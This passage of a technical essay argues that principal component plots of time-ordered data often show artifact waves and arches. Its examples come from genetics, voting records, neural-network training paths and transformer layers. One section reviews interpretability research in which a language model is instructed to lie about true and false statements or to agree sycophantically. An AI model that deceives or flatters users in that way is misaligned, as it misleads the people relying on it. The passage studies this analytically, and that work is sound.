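Checking whether a network still works with only its leading components also can't rule out phantom oscillations. *From Neurons to Neutrons* uses this test as evidence that its components are meaningful. The experiment projected a network's activations onto their first few components, set the rest to zero and passed the result through the remaining layers. The network recovered most of its accuracy with relatively few components. However, slow waves reconstruct any smooth data efficiently, so phantom oscillations could also preserve most of the accuracy.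 The experiment shows that the network uses information in the high-variance directions, but not that each component is a separate concept.

Dyer and Kording suggest that methods with different assumptions may suit some data better. Convolutional models, for example, can detect a pattern wherever it occurs, so they don't need a new component to represent a delayed copy. But they also warn that every such method looks for projections that are special in some way, and that more flexible methods can also find structure that isn't there.

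### Waves on the map of human genes

These waves affected how population geneticists interpreted human history. Starting in 1978, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied PCA to the frequencies of gene variants in different places and drew each component as a map. They interpreted gradients and waves across continents as traces of particular ancient migrations.

Novembre and Stephens simulated populations on a square grid, with people moving only between neighbouring populations at a constant rate and no large migrations or expansions. They sampled 225 populations, analysed 500 genetic sites and repeated the simulation ten times. Principal component 1 was always a gradient across the map, and component 2 was a gradient at right angles to it. Component 3 was typically shaped like a saddle, and component 4 like a mound or bowl. Cavalli-Sforza's maps contain similar patterns.

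The constant-diagonal argument explains these shapes. On a square grid, each wave is the product of an east–west wave and a north–south wave. The two slowest vary by half a cycle in one direction and stay constant in the other. These are the two gradients, and because they have equal variance, their angle on the map is due to chance. The product of two half-cycles is a saddle, and the sum of a full east–west cycle and a full north–south cycle is a mound or bowl.

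Agreement between independent data sets is also weaker evidence than it seems. About ten of the 45 possible pairs of simulations had roughly the same maps for components 1 and 2, including the direction of the gradients, even though their migration histories were independent.

Statistical significance doesn't solve the problem either. In a simulation of 50 individuals from populations along a line, a standard test found 12 significant components, although a single coordinate was enough to specify where each individual lived. The test correctly rejected the idea that the individuals all came from one well-mixed population, but it could not show that there were 12 separate historical causes.

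*Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* (2022) criticises Cavalli-Sforza's group for interpreting six components without a null hypothesis. Robert Sokal and colleagues had found that the mapping method could produce geographic trends from spatially random data. Cavalli-Sforza's group replied that Sokal's sampling scheme was extremely irregular. Sokal did not deny that the migrations had happened, but he disputed that the maps revealed them.

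McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, explains why a PCA map can't show which history produced it. For common genetic data, positions on the map depend on how long ago, on average, each pair of genomes last shared an ancestor, and different histories can give the same average times. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, add a model of how genetic similarity declines with distance, so that the analysis can separate this decline from other population structure.

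### What a horseshoe gets right

An arch can still contain useful information. Greenish warblers live in a ring around the Tibetan plateau, but the eastern and western populations don't interbreed where they meet in Siberia, so genetically the ring is more like a line. When Novembre and Stephens reanalysed the birds' genetic markers, they found a horseshoe instead of a circle. Component 1 tracked a bird's position along the ring, which is a real ordering. Component 2 tracked the bird's distance from the middle of the line, so it didn't represent a second property of the birds.

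In the best-known analysis of horseshoes, *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied 401 members of the US House of Representatives and 669 roll-call votes from 2005. They measured the distance between two members by how often the two voted differently, and gave less weight to differences between large distances. Multidimensional scaling then produced two horseshoes, one for each party. PCA of the votes gave a similar picture.

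To explain the curves, they placed the members of a party at equal intervals on a left–right line. Each bill divides the line at a random point, and members on opposite sides vote differently. Each step along the line therefore changes a new set of votes, just as each step of a random walk adds a new displacement. The squared distance between two members' voting records grows in proportion to the members' separation on the line, so PCA of the votes gives the same cosine waves as a random walk.

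When distant pairs are given less weight, the similarity of two members falls exponentially with their separation. The first two waves then have frequencies of 3.67 and 6.39 radians over the whole line. Onatski and Wang's wandering series with a weak pull towards a centre have almost the same frequencies, because their similarity declines in the same way. Component 1 reaches its extremes shortly before the ends of the line and then turns back, so the tips of the arch curl inwards. Ranking members by component 1 alone would misplace some of the outermost 7% at each end, but following the curve recovers their order.

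In the model with two parties, component 1 separates the parties, while components 2 and 3 order the members within them. But component 1 also bends within each party, with values at both ends about 20% closer to zero than in the middle. Someone who interpreted component 1 as partisanship would wrongly conclude that a party's most extreme and most moderate members are both closer to the other party than its middle members are. In the model, every member is equally far from everyone in the other party. The bend appears because members in the middle have more close neighbours in their own party.

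Diaconis and colleagues compared the order in the real data with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group that scored members on 20 votes. The two rankings mostly agreed, but some members were exceptions. The Republicans Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht each took the liberal position on three of the 20 votes, but never on the same bill, and they ranked 248th and 373rd along the curves. The order reflected who voted together, which was related to ideology but not identical to it.

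Ecologists often see the same horseshoe pattern when they compare places by their species or conditions. In one Belgian data set that Diaconis and colleagues mention, the order of places along a pronounced horseshoe closely followed altitude. Ecologists have developed methods to remove such bends while keeping the order.

### Edges, gaps and changes of pace

Similarity in real data is rarely perfectly stationary, partly because of edges. In Novembre and Stephens's simulations, individuals near either end of a line were more similar to one another than their separation alone would predict. Differences between directions also affect the components' shapes. When migration was ten times as high north–south as east–west, the four standard map shapes disappeared, but the components were still waves.

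The random-walk derivation can be extended to show how uneven spacing changes the waves. If V is the diagonal matrix whose entries vₜ are the mean squared lengths of the steps, then L becomes DᵀV⁻¹D and the rest of the argument is unchanged. This L also describes a row of equal masses joined by springs, where spring t has stiffness 1/vₜ. The principal components are the row's vibration modes, and the slowest modes have the most variance.

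A large gap between two points corresponds to a very weak spring. In the slowest vibration, the weights on either side move almost as two solid blocks in opposite directions, and the next vibrations are waves within each block. Novembre and Stephens found this pattern when they sampled 22 individuals from one end of a continuous habitat and 28 from the other. Component 1 separated the two groups, components 2 and 3 gave positions within them, and components 4 and 5 gave distances from each group's centre. The groups looked like separate populations because nobody had sampled the places between them. McVean also found that uneven sampling strongly influences PCA plots. Sampling at different times can have a similar effect, and *Factor analysis of ancient population genomic samples* (2020) notes that differences in the ages of DNA samples can change the principal axes.

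The bend in the arch moves when the random walk changes pace. If the steps of a long, high-dimensional walk are three times as long in the first half of the recording as in the second, solving the spring equation puts the turning point of component 2 one third of the way through the recording, when the walk has covered exactly half of its total distance. A comment on the LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* describes a similar effect in systems that develop in stages, where the turning point tends to fall at the midpoint of development even when that is far from the midpoint in time. The location of a bend can therefore indicate when change was fast or slow, even if the direction of every step was random.

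## What PCA plots of training can and cannot show

Machine-learning researchers began plotting training runs with PCA before most of them knew what a random walk looks like in such a plot. According to hardmath123, Eliana Lorch applied PCA to snapshots of a network's parameters in 2016 and found oscillations and Lissajous curves that were hard to explain. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) then used PCA to plot the training paths of image classifiers on maps of the loss. Two components held between 40% and 90% of the variance, and the paper concluded that training paths are very low-dimensional and consist mostly of movement towards a nearby minimum.

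But the first two components of a random walk hold 76% of its variance, which is well inside that range. As further evidence, the paper reported that a random direction captured orders of magnitude less variation than the line from the initial parameters to the final ones. This is also true of a random walk. If a walk starts at the origin, the inner product of xₜ with the endpoint xₙ is about t, and the endpoint is about √n away. The walk's coordinate along the line to its endpoint is therefore t/√n, which rises steadily from 0 to √n. Evenly spaced numbers over that range have a variance of n/12, and the walk's total variance per point is n/6. So half the variance lies along the line, while a random direction in 10,000 dimensions gets about 0.01%.

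The lower figures in the range don't need a special explanation either, because a pull towards a centre spreads the variance over more components. In the earlier example of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with αn = 10, the first two components held 34% of the variance.

Some paths in the plots had a kink where the researchers cut the learning rate, which is harder to explain with a random walk. The cut makes every step smaller, but smaller steps alone wouldn't cause a kink. In the spring equation for walks with uneven steps, a sudden drop in step size slows every component by the same factor, so the plotted path slows down but keeps its direction. The paper's explanation is that noise had kept the network circling a minimum, and that the network fell inwards when the noise dropped. This requires a real pull towards the minimum, so the kinks are better evidence about the loss than the variance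 shares are.

### Two networks compared with a walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared random walks with the training trajectories of two image classifiers. They trained a linear model for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-50 for 150,000 steps on the much larger ImageNet. They saved the parameters at every step in three windows of 1,500 steps, at the beginning, middle and end of training. ResNet-50 has too many parameters for direct PCA, so they first projected its parameters onto 30,000 random directions, which roughly preserves the inner products in the Gram matrix.

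ResNet-50's variances generally followed the random-walk law, except that the variance of component 1 was too large, especially at the end of training. Its plots from the middle of training looked almost identical to those of a random walk, apart from the outward turn at the ends of the arch. The linear model resembled a random walk less closely. Its path was more directed at the start, and by the middle of training the components after the first had similar variances, as they do in an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

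Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein attributed the excess in ResNet-50's component 1 to drift, but momentum would produce some of it without drift. They trained ResNet-50 with a momentum of 0.9842, which alone raises component 1 from 61% to about 68% in a window of 1,500 steps, according to the momentum formula.

Over a whole run, both networks took larger steps early than late, which gave their plots long tails. To test whether shrinking steps could explain this shape, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear regression on artificial data, measured how quickly its steps shrank, and ran a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate. The plots of the regression and the walk looked very similar. Shrinking steps also concentrate the variance in the first few components. If the mean squared step falls exponentially to almost nothing, solving the spring equation shows that the first component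 explains about 69% of the variance and the second about 13%.

The arch in a PCA plot of training reveals very little about whether a network is learning. ResNet-50 reached a final accuracy of 71% at classifying images, yet its plots looked almost like those of pure noise. The plots can still be useful, because departures from a random walk are informative. *GradVis* (2019), which presents a tool for visualising training, went too far in reporting these results as showing that PCA plots of training always contain the same patterns and are therefore useless.

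### Later claims of low dimension

Recent papers report even larger variance shares. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) studied networks that learn to solve differential equations, using two objectives, the standard physics-informed one and the deep Ritz method. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) plotted the training of a toy classifier and of LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, and inferred that the later principal components matter much less.

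| Path | Component 1 | Component 2 | First two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long random walk | 61% | 15% | 76% |
| Random walk with exponentially shrinking steps | 69% | 13% | 82% |
| Physics-informed objective | 79.7% | 12.5% | 92.2% |
| Deep Ritz method | 78.7% | 16.4% | 95.1% |
| LeNet-5 and toy classifier | | | over 90% |

The figure for the small classifiers is hard to interpret without the number of checkpoints, because even a random walk with only four steps has 88% of its variance in two components.

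A random walk with steady drift can't reproduce the results for the physics-informed networks. Drift leaves component 2 and all the other even-numbered components unchanged, so their variances still fall as 1/k², and components 4, 6, 8 and so on should together hold 0.64 times as much variance as component 2. For the deep Ritz method, that would leave at least 10.6% of the variance outside the first two components, but the measured figure was 4.9%. For the physics-informed objective, the minimum is 8.1% and the measured figure was 7.8%. These paths were smoother than a walk with drift, so successive steps must have kept similar directions for longer. Strong momentum or a gentle slope in the loss can cause this. Any path that bends slowly will have a large share of its variance in the first two components, so high shares aren't evidence that the task or the network confines training to a plane.

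The paper also found that the loss was convex in the plane of the first two components and suggested that training may never encounter the non-convex parts. But the plane is only a slice of the loss surface, and *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* warns that a surface can look convex in a slice without being convex.

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) makes the stronger claim that networks with different architectures, optimisers and initial weights all move along the same low-dimensional surface during training. It compared the networks by their predicted probabilities, which places every checkpoint in a space of between a million and 100 million dimensions. Independent random walks can't produce a shared surface, because in many dimensions they move at right angles to one another, so each extra network would add dimensions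 of its own.

A shared drift could produce part of the result, because the training paths run between the same two regions. Untrained networks tend to make similarly uninformed predictions, and networks that fit every training label make the same predictions on the training data. The similarity of the routes between these regions is more informative. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the low dimension to the task rather than to any limit on what the networks can represent. Its argument relies on linear models, which have similar training paths and are simple enough to analyse mathematically.

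*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports a related result for pretraining, the main phase of a language model's training. In a joint PCA of checkpoints from all sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, the leading components changed in much the same way at every size, while the later ones looked more like noise. Independent random walks wouldn't overlap like this, but a shared drift from learning to predict the same kind of text would be enough to produce the overlap.

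A low-dimensional path doesn't make the network itself low-dimensional. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applied PCA to the unembedding matrix, which converts a model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. It analysed each checkpoint separately, so the points were tokens rather than moments in time and the random-walk artifact could not arise. For Pythia-1B, PCA would need about 1,360 to 1,660 components to match the explained variance of a sparse dictionary, a learned set of directions from which each token uses only a few. The paper also compared checkpoints directly and found that the leading directions in the Pythia models moved most early in training, particularly between steps 128 and 512, which dates the change without relying on a bend in a plot.

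### A bend towards ridge regression

A bend in a PCA plot does not necessarily mark the moment when a network changed course. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* studies one such bend in transformers that learn to do regression from examples in their input. Each input contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights, called the task, stay the same within an input, and the transformer must predict each y from the pairs before it.

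The researchers trained 24 small transformers that differed only in how many tasks their training data contained. One received a new task for every sequence, and the others had between one and 32,768 tasks. A model can do well by memorising its tasks and averaging their predictions, with more weight on the tasks that fit the examples so far. It can also do well by using ridge regression, a standard method that assumes only that each task's regression weights come from a bell curve, so it also works on new tasks. Memorising has the lowest error on the training tasks, but its advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

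The researchers ran 2,203 checkpoints of every model on the same 512 sequences and treated each checkpoint's 8,192 predictions as one point. They then ran PCA on the points from all the models together, which they call joint trajectory PCA. The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance.

This is much less than the 76% for a single random walk, but it is better evidence of shared structure. All 24 models started from the same parameters. If their predictions had then followed independent random walks of equal size, each walk, measured from the shared start, would have about 81% of its variance in its own leading wave. The walks would be at right angles to one another, so combining them in one component would not capture more variance. Each of the top two components would hold about 81%/24 of the total, and the two together would hold roughly 7%. The actual share is four times as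 large, so the models' predictions must have changed partly in the same directions.

Component 1 tracked the models' error on the test sequences and so roughly measured their progress. Component 2 was related to the difference between the two ideal strategies, memorising and ridge regression. These strategies were left out of the PCA and added to the plot afterwards. Models trained on few tasks moved straight towards the memorising solution. Models trained on 16 to 128 tasks first moved towards ridge regression, then turned towards memorising. Models trained on at least 362 tasks reached ridge regression and stayed there.

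The paper warns that Lissajous curves also have turning points like these, and says the bend is credible only because it agrees with another measurement, the out-of-distribution loss (here, the error on tasks that were not in the training data). For models with 16 to 128 tasks, this error fell and then rose again, as expected if a model learns a general method and later stops using it. The error was lowest at about step 2,600 for the model with 16 tasks and at about step 14,700 for the model with 128. Component 2 turned at about the same times.

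Two further checks support this reading. The researchers measured the distance between each model's predictions and those of the two strategies in the full output space, without PCA, to see which models were close to ridge regression when their error on new tasks was lowest. They also found that component 2 depended most on predictions early in a sequence, where the two strategies differ most because the model has seen few examples. The wave artifact gives no reason to expect this dependence.

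The shape of the plot was less reliable. The researchers had saved extra checkpoints early in training, and when they repeated the PCA with only evenly spaced checkpoints, the curves were fairly different. PCA gives more weight to periods with more checkpoints, so the checkpoint schedule affects which changes appear in the leading components.

The paper explains the detour with a result from Bayesian statistics. With n training examples, the cost of a solution is approximately

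nℓ + λ log n,

where ℓ is its loss and λ is its complexity, measured by a quantity called the local learning coefficient. If ridge regression is simpler but less accurate, it has the lower cost at first. As n grows, the loss term outweighs the complexity term and memorising becomes cheaper. The researchers' estimates fit this account in part. The complexity of the memorising solution rose with the number of tasks, and overtook that of ridge regression at around the number where the detours began. But the theory also predicts that every model with a finite number of tasks should eventually leave ridge regression, and the models with the most tasks never did. Transformers also don't train by Bayesian inference, so the formula is only an analogy for what happens during training.

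Joint PCA gives weaker evidence of a new training stage when the paths all come from the same training run. *Structural Inference* (2025) applies it to the attention heads of a small language model, the parts that move information between tokens. Each path tracks how the model responds to a different dataset during training. Because the paths share one training history, a change in the pace of training could bend them all together, so their agreement would not independently confirm a new stage.

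*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) maps tokens instead of plotting a path through training. It positions them by how strongly each attention head affects their prediction, with a separate map for each of four checkpoints. Tokens of the same kind gathered together as training progressed, and models trained from three other random initialisations developed similar maps. Because the points in each map are tokens, the artifacts of time-ordered data don't apply, although the mapping method, UMAP, introduces its own distortions.

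### The developmental-clock conjecture

*The purposeful drunkard* describes how a random walk fooled its author. While using a sampler that takes noisy steps through a network's parameters, the author and a colleague plotted the top two principal components and saw strange curves. Every other measurement suggested that the sampler was unbiased, so they concluded that it must be biased in some hidden directions. The author tried the same plot on a random walk only later. The post recommends being suspicious of any attractive picture from PCA.

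In the comments, a researcher who has used trajectory PCA agreed that many people had misread such plots, but warned against ignoring them. The commenter conjectured that if a system develops in stages, PCA will tend to use the Lissajous curves as coordinates for locating those stages. Component 1 would act as a developmental clock, component 2 would split the clock's range in half, and later components would divide it further, like a binary tree. The turning points would then be meaningful, even though a random walk has them too. The commenter had made some progress towards a proof before moving on to other work, and told readers to take the idea "with a grain of salt". The commenter also did not claim that the midpoint is linked in general to abrupt changes in the system.

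A simple case shows why the conjecture is plausible. Suppose a network spends equal amounts of time in three states that are equally far apart. Its checkpoints form three clusters at the corners of a triangle, with the middle state at the bend, so the bend correctly marks a real stage. A steady random walk also produces a bend, but its points fill in the whole arch instead of forming clusters separated by gaps.

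### Optimisation paths and a matched random walk

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) tested for such gaps in *Progressive Cramming* and also compared their paths with a simulated random walk. Their paths came from optimising an input, not a network's parameters. In cramming, researchers freeze a language model and adjust a single input vector until the model can reproduce a whole text from it. Tarasov and colleagues added one token of the text at a time, starting each stage from the previous stage's vector. The successive vectors form the path.

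Across their main models, about 30 to 100 components held 99% of a path's variance, in spaces of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 dimensions. A long random walk gives a similar count, because by the 1/k² law its first 61 components hold 99% of its variance, whatever the number of dimensions.

A random walk built for each text served as a closer comparison. It had the same number of steps as the real path and the same step lengths in shuffled order, but each step went in a random direction.

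| Model | Average stages | Components for 99%, real path | Components for 99%, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 38 | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 53 | 15.3 | 18.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 335 | 33.2 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 | 82.8 | 51.3 |

The three smaller models needed only slightly fewer components than their random walks, so most of their low dimension comes from adding up steps. Llama-3.1-8B needed 1.6 times as many components as its walk. Tarasov and colleagues interpret this excess as organised movement between separate regions, though they treat the comparison as supporting evidence rather than proof.

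A pull towards a centre could also explain the higher count. The variance formula for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process implies that a pull with a memory of about 30% of the path's length would raise the count by a similar factor. Llama's optimiser, AdamW, usually includes a weak pull towards zero. Llama's path was therefore not a free random walk, but the comparison doesn't identify what made it different.

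The number of stages also matters. When the researchers added 128 tokens at a time for SmolLM2-1.7B, they could compress texts of about the same length as before, but the count fell from 33 to 2.4. The path then had only a few points, which can't span many dimensions.

To test for stages, the researchers checked whether large jumps tended to follow large jumps, and small jumps to follow small ones. The correlation between the sizes of neighbouring jumps was about zero for the two smallest models, 0.11 for SmolLM2-1.7B and 0.44 for Llama-3.1-8B. Shuffling the order of the jumps removed the correlation. They concluded that the larger models' paths stay in one region for a while and then leap to another. However, a gradual change in jump size along the path would also produce a correlation that shuffling removes.

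Their other experiments are more direct evidence that a low-dimensional path does not imply a low-dimensional problem. Starting from the same vector, they crammed the same texts with different learning rates. The resulting vectors reproduced the text equally well, but they were about 1.5 to 1.6 times as far from one another as from the starting point, and they lay in largely unrelated directions. Good solutions were therefore spread over many dimensions, even though each path to one occupied few. The researchers also rebuilt Llama's vectors from their principal components. Reproducing the text almost perfectly took substantially more than the roughly 83 components that held 99% of the variance.

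## Curved paths through a model's layers and along its tokens

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so an activation's path through the model is a running total, like a random walk with one step per layer. A typical model has a few dozen layers but thousands of dimensions, so the layers' outputs can be nearly perpendicular to one another. If they are, a PCA plot of the path will show an arch regardless of what the layers compute.

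### The baseline for layers

The first row below assumes 32 layers whose outputs have equal length and are all at right angles to one another, giving a path of 33 points including the start. In real models the outputs tend to grow with depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the length of the residual stream increases by about 4.5% a layer in OpenAI's older GPT-2 XL. If perpendicular outputs cause this steady growth, they must grow at the same rate, so the second row uses steps that lengthen by 5% a layer. Both rows are calculated from the random-walk formulas and the spring equation, not measured in a model.

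| Layer outputs | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Arch turns at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 61% | 15% | 7% | Layer 16 |
| Growing 5% a layer | 62% | 15% | 7% | About layer 22 |

The last step in the second row is 4.5 times as long as the first, yet the shares of variance hardly change. The arch bends later because it bends where the walk has covered half its total distance. A bend two thirds of the way through a model therefore doesn't show that the model's processing changes there.

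Real layer outputs are not exactly perpendicular to the residual stream they are added to. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures the cosine between each layer's output and the stream. The cosine is zero if the two are perpendicular, positive if the layer strengthens what is already in the stream, and negative if it erases some of it. It was near zero in the first layer but changed with depth.

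Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compared 16 language models with a similar baseline. They rated the similarity of each pair of layers from 0 to 1, based on how the two layers arrange 10,000 passages of text. Their "effective depth" is one divided by the average similarity over all pairs, including each layer paired with itself. If the layers' outputs are uncorrelated and equally large, an earlier layer s and a later layer t have a similarity of s/t. Over L layers the average is then (L + 1)/(2L), so the effective depth is 2L/(L + 1), which is always less than two. A 32-layer model in which every layer did something different would have an effective depth of 1.94, so Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading a low value as a sign of wasted layers.

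Fifteen of the 16 models scored 20% to 44% below the baseline. The exception, Gemma-3-12b, did too once the researchers limited the influence of unusually long activation vectors. Correlations between the outputs of different layers largely explained the gap, while the uneven sizes of the outputs and the shared starting state did not. Real paths are therefore probably smoother than a random walk, and this smoothness would put even more variance on the first few components.

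### Orbits and attractors in Llama

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treated the layers of Llama 3.1 8B as time steps. They recorded the residual stream twice in each of the 32 layers, at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, so each passage gave a path of 64 points. They ran PCA on all the points together and found that the individual paths and their average were curved. A neural network trained to compress each activation to two numbers also produced curved paths.

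The baseline predicts a curve in the PCA plot because the average path is itself a running total. Growing steps could also explain why later layers needed fewer components than early ones, since the longest activation vectors dominate a PCA that pools all the layers.

Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each of the 4,096 coordinates against its own rate of change from layer to layer and counted how many times the path turned. The average was 10.74 turns, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They described the paths as resembling unstable periodic orbits, a claim that doesn't depend on PCA.

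A random walk turns about as often. Any quantity tends to circle when plotted against its rate of change, because the point moves right while the rate is positive and left while it is negative. Suppose the steps are independent and normally distributed, and the rate at each point is the average of the steps before and after it. Rescaling the vertical axis barely affects the count, and after rescaling, each displacement has a correlation of 1/√2 with the previous displacement rotated by a quarter-turn. The average rotation is a quarter-turn times this correlation, or √2/8 of a turn. A path of 64 points has 62 such rotations, which add up to about 11 turns. If the rate is the next step instead, the total is about 8.

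The shuffle control doesn't rule this out. Shuffling the points after computing their rates breaks the link between the rate and the next movement, so the count falls to zero for a random walk too. Fernando and Guitchounts did not run a random-walk control, but they noted that the turns were jagged and often spiralled outwards, as they would in a random walk with growing steps.

Their evidence for attractors comes from replacing the activation at one layer with a point from a grid in the plane of the first two principal components, then following it through the later layers. A random walk's steps don't depend on its position, so a displaced walk stays displaced, and a return to the original path would be evidence of a real pull.

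The results are hard to interpret, however, partly because two versions of *Transformer Dynamics* disagree. In the full paper, paths recovered most reliably after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, and often ended far away after changes at layer 0. In a shorter conference version, paths were pulled back at layers 0 and 7 but moved without returning at later layers. The test also used a single short prompt, and the replacement set everything outside the two-component plane to its average, so the model received activations unlike any it would normally produce.

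In a follow-up, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) worked in the full space and computed each layer's Jacobian for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in the layer's input on its output. About 98% of the eigenvalues were complex, and each pair of complex eigenvalues describes a rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. But the eigenvalues of large random matrices are also mostly complex. By a standard result, an n-by-n matrix of independent, normally distributed numbers has on average only about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues. For n = 4,096 that is 51, so about 99% are complex.

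Their comparison with an untrained copy of OLMo is more informative. They found that the effective number of directions in which a small change at the first layer could still affect the last fell from about 326 before training to 42 at the end. The random-walk baseline can't explain this drop, because they measured how the network responds to changes, not the positions along a path.

### Bundles of paths and rotation from projection

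In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the paths of different texts through a model. They split Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and followed the last token of each through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. The paths formed a tight, curved bundle. To estimate its dimension, they kept only the leading components after each layer and measured the effect on the model's predictions. With 256 components, the predictions changed by about 10% of the difference between predictions for unrelated texts.

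The random-walk artifact doesn't explain the figure of 256. The researchers fitted the components across texts, separately at each layer, so the points had no time order that could produce waves. A single walk through 24 layers also spans at most 23 dimensions. But the figure depends on how much error one accepts, because the predictions changed only gradually as the researchers removed components.

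The bundle itself is less surprising, because all the paths will follow one curve if each layer adds much the same vector to every text, even if those shared vectors point in random directions. Random tokens produced a similar bundle, although a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. In a version of GPT-2 with randomised weights, the paths were straight and nearly parallel. So training shapes the paths, but the researchers did not compare them with random walks.

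Sarfati and colleagues also modelled each path as a rotation and stretch at every layer plus random noise. Quemy's *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) fitted similar equations to two small Pythia models and tested them against artificial flows. Each path averaged activations over many texts. The path for "dog", for example, used every position where "dog" was the next token.

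Quemy first reduced the smaller model's activations from 768 dimensions to 16 principal components. Rotation then made up 4% to 45% of the predictable movement, depending on the layer. Quemy also built an artificial flow that could not rotate in the full space, but in 16 components rotation appeared to make up 1% to 23% of its predictable movement. A second artificial flow, which kept the real network's linear map between layers, including its rotation, gave 3% to 42%. Much of the measured rotation is therefore real, but projection alone can create a sizeable amount.

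Projection also exaggerated nonlinearity. Quemy made the artificial flow's steps linear at full width, apart from a constant shift and noise. When projected onto 16 components, the artificial flow still showed 88% as much apparent nonlinearity as the real flow. At full width, only about 3% of the movement of the averaged paths was nonlinear, compared with about 17% for individual activations.

Another of Quemy's experiments shows that a token's deviations from the common flow persist from layer to layer, unlike the steps of a random walk, which are independent. Paths simulated with fresh noise at every layer had only 0.45 to 0.91 times the spread of real paths before the final step. When each simulated token instead reused the sequence of prediction errors from one real token, the ratio was 0.93 to 1.19.

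### Reversed directions when a model lies

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, measured rotation using cosines computed in the full activation space, and used PCA plots only as illustrations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. At each layer, they calculated the difference between the average activations for true and for false statements, once for each instruction. The two difference vectors were nearly parallel in early layers but nearly opposite in late ones. OLMo and Qwen models showed similar patterns, though OLMo's were noisier.

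A random walk would not produce this reversal, because if later layers added independent vectors to the two directions, the cosine between them would drift towards 0, not −1. The researchers measured the change as the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half to any layer in the second. The average drop for lying was 1.45, so the cosine must typically have fallen to about −0.45 or lower.

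However, the reversal doesn't require an existing direction to rotate. Suppose both conditions contain a vector v for whether the statement is true, and later layers add a perpendicular vector a for the answer the model is about to give. The honest direction becomes v + a and the lying direction v − a, because a lie reverses the answer. The cosine between them is

(|v|² − |a|²)/(|v|² + |a|²).

As a gets longer, this cosine falls smoothly from 1 through 0 towards −1, even though neither v nor a changes direction. It reaches −0.8 when a is three times as long as v. The cosines are consistent with both this explanation and the paper's interpretation, in which the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms its representation.

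To test whether chance could explain the drops, Yang and colleagues shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times. The drops for lying (p < 0.0001) and for a task about seeing objects from another person's viewpoint were far larger than expected by chance. But for sycophancy, where the model had to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, the average drop of 1.16 was no larger than expected by chance (p = 0.63). Noise can easily produce a large drop because the measure takes the largest of 256 differences between layers. Hallucination, included as a negative control, had a smaller drop of 0.88, but it was significant.

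Yang and colleagues also copied the activity of selected attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. Changing a few heads moved both the answers and the measured rotation towards those of the lying runs, while changing randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the rotation and the lying have a common cause, rather than one causing the other.

### Paths along tokens

Activations also form a path from one token to the next within a text. Neighbouring tokens share almost all their context and have nearly the same position, so their activations tend to be similar even though the path is not a running total. If similarity depends mainly on how far apart two tokens are, PCA will return slow waves, as it does for other smooth data.

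If the influence of context fades over about 100 tokens in a text of 1,000, the corresponding Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process has αn = 10, and its first two components account for 34% of the variance. Differences between individual words act like measurement noise, which would lower that share but not necessarily hide the waves. Yang and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 that found non-stationary structure along tokens, so the similarity is also unlikely to be perfectly stationary.

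The first token can distort such a plot much more. Gahtan and colleagues found that its activation in Llama-3.1-8B reaches about 310 times the usual length at layer 2. In a 1,000-token path where the other activations have roughly equal length, the first token would account for about 99% of the variance. Component 1 would then mostly separate it from the rest.

Several papers study a model's written reasoning as a path. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) follows activations from sentence to sentence and reports that 40 components hold about half the variance. PCA ignores order, so shuffling these activations wouldn't change the figure. It describes the activations as a set, and can't show that reasoning follows a low-dimensional path through them.

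*Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) reports that reasoning paths collapse onto low-dimensional manifolds in every model evaluated. It argues that the collapse must arise during inference, since no bottleneck in the architecture imposes it. But a random walk also has a low participation ratio, about 2.5, without any bottleneck. A generic effect would also produce the same result across models and types of question. Comparing each path with a random walk of the same length, and with the same model's activations on ordinary text, would show whether the low dimension is related to reasoning.

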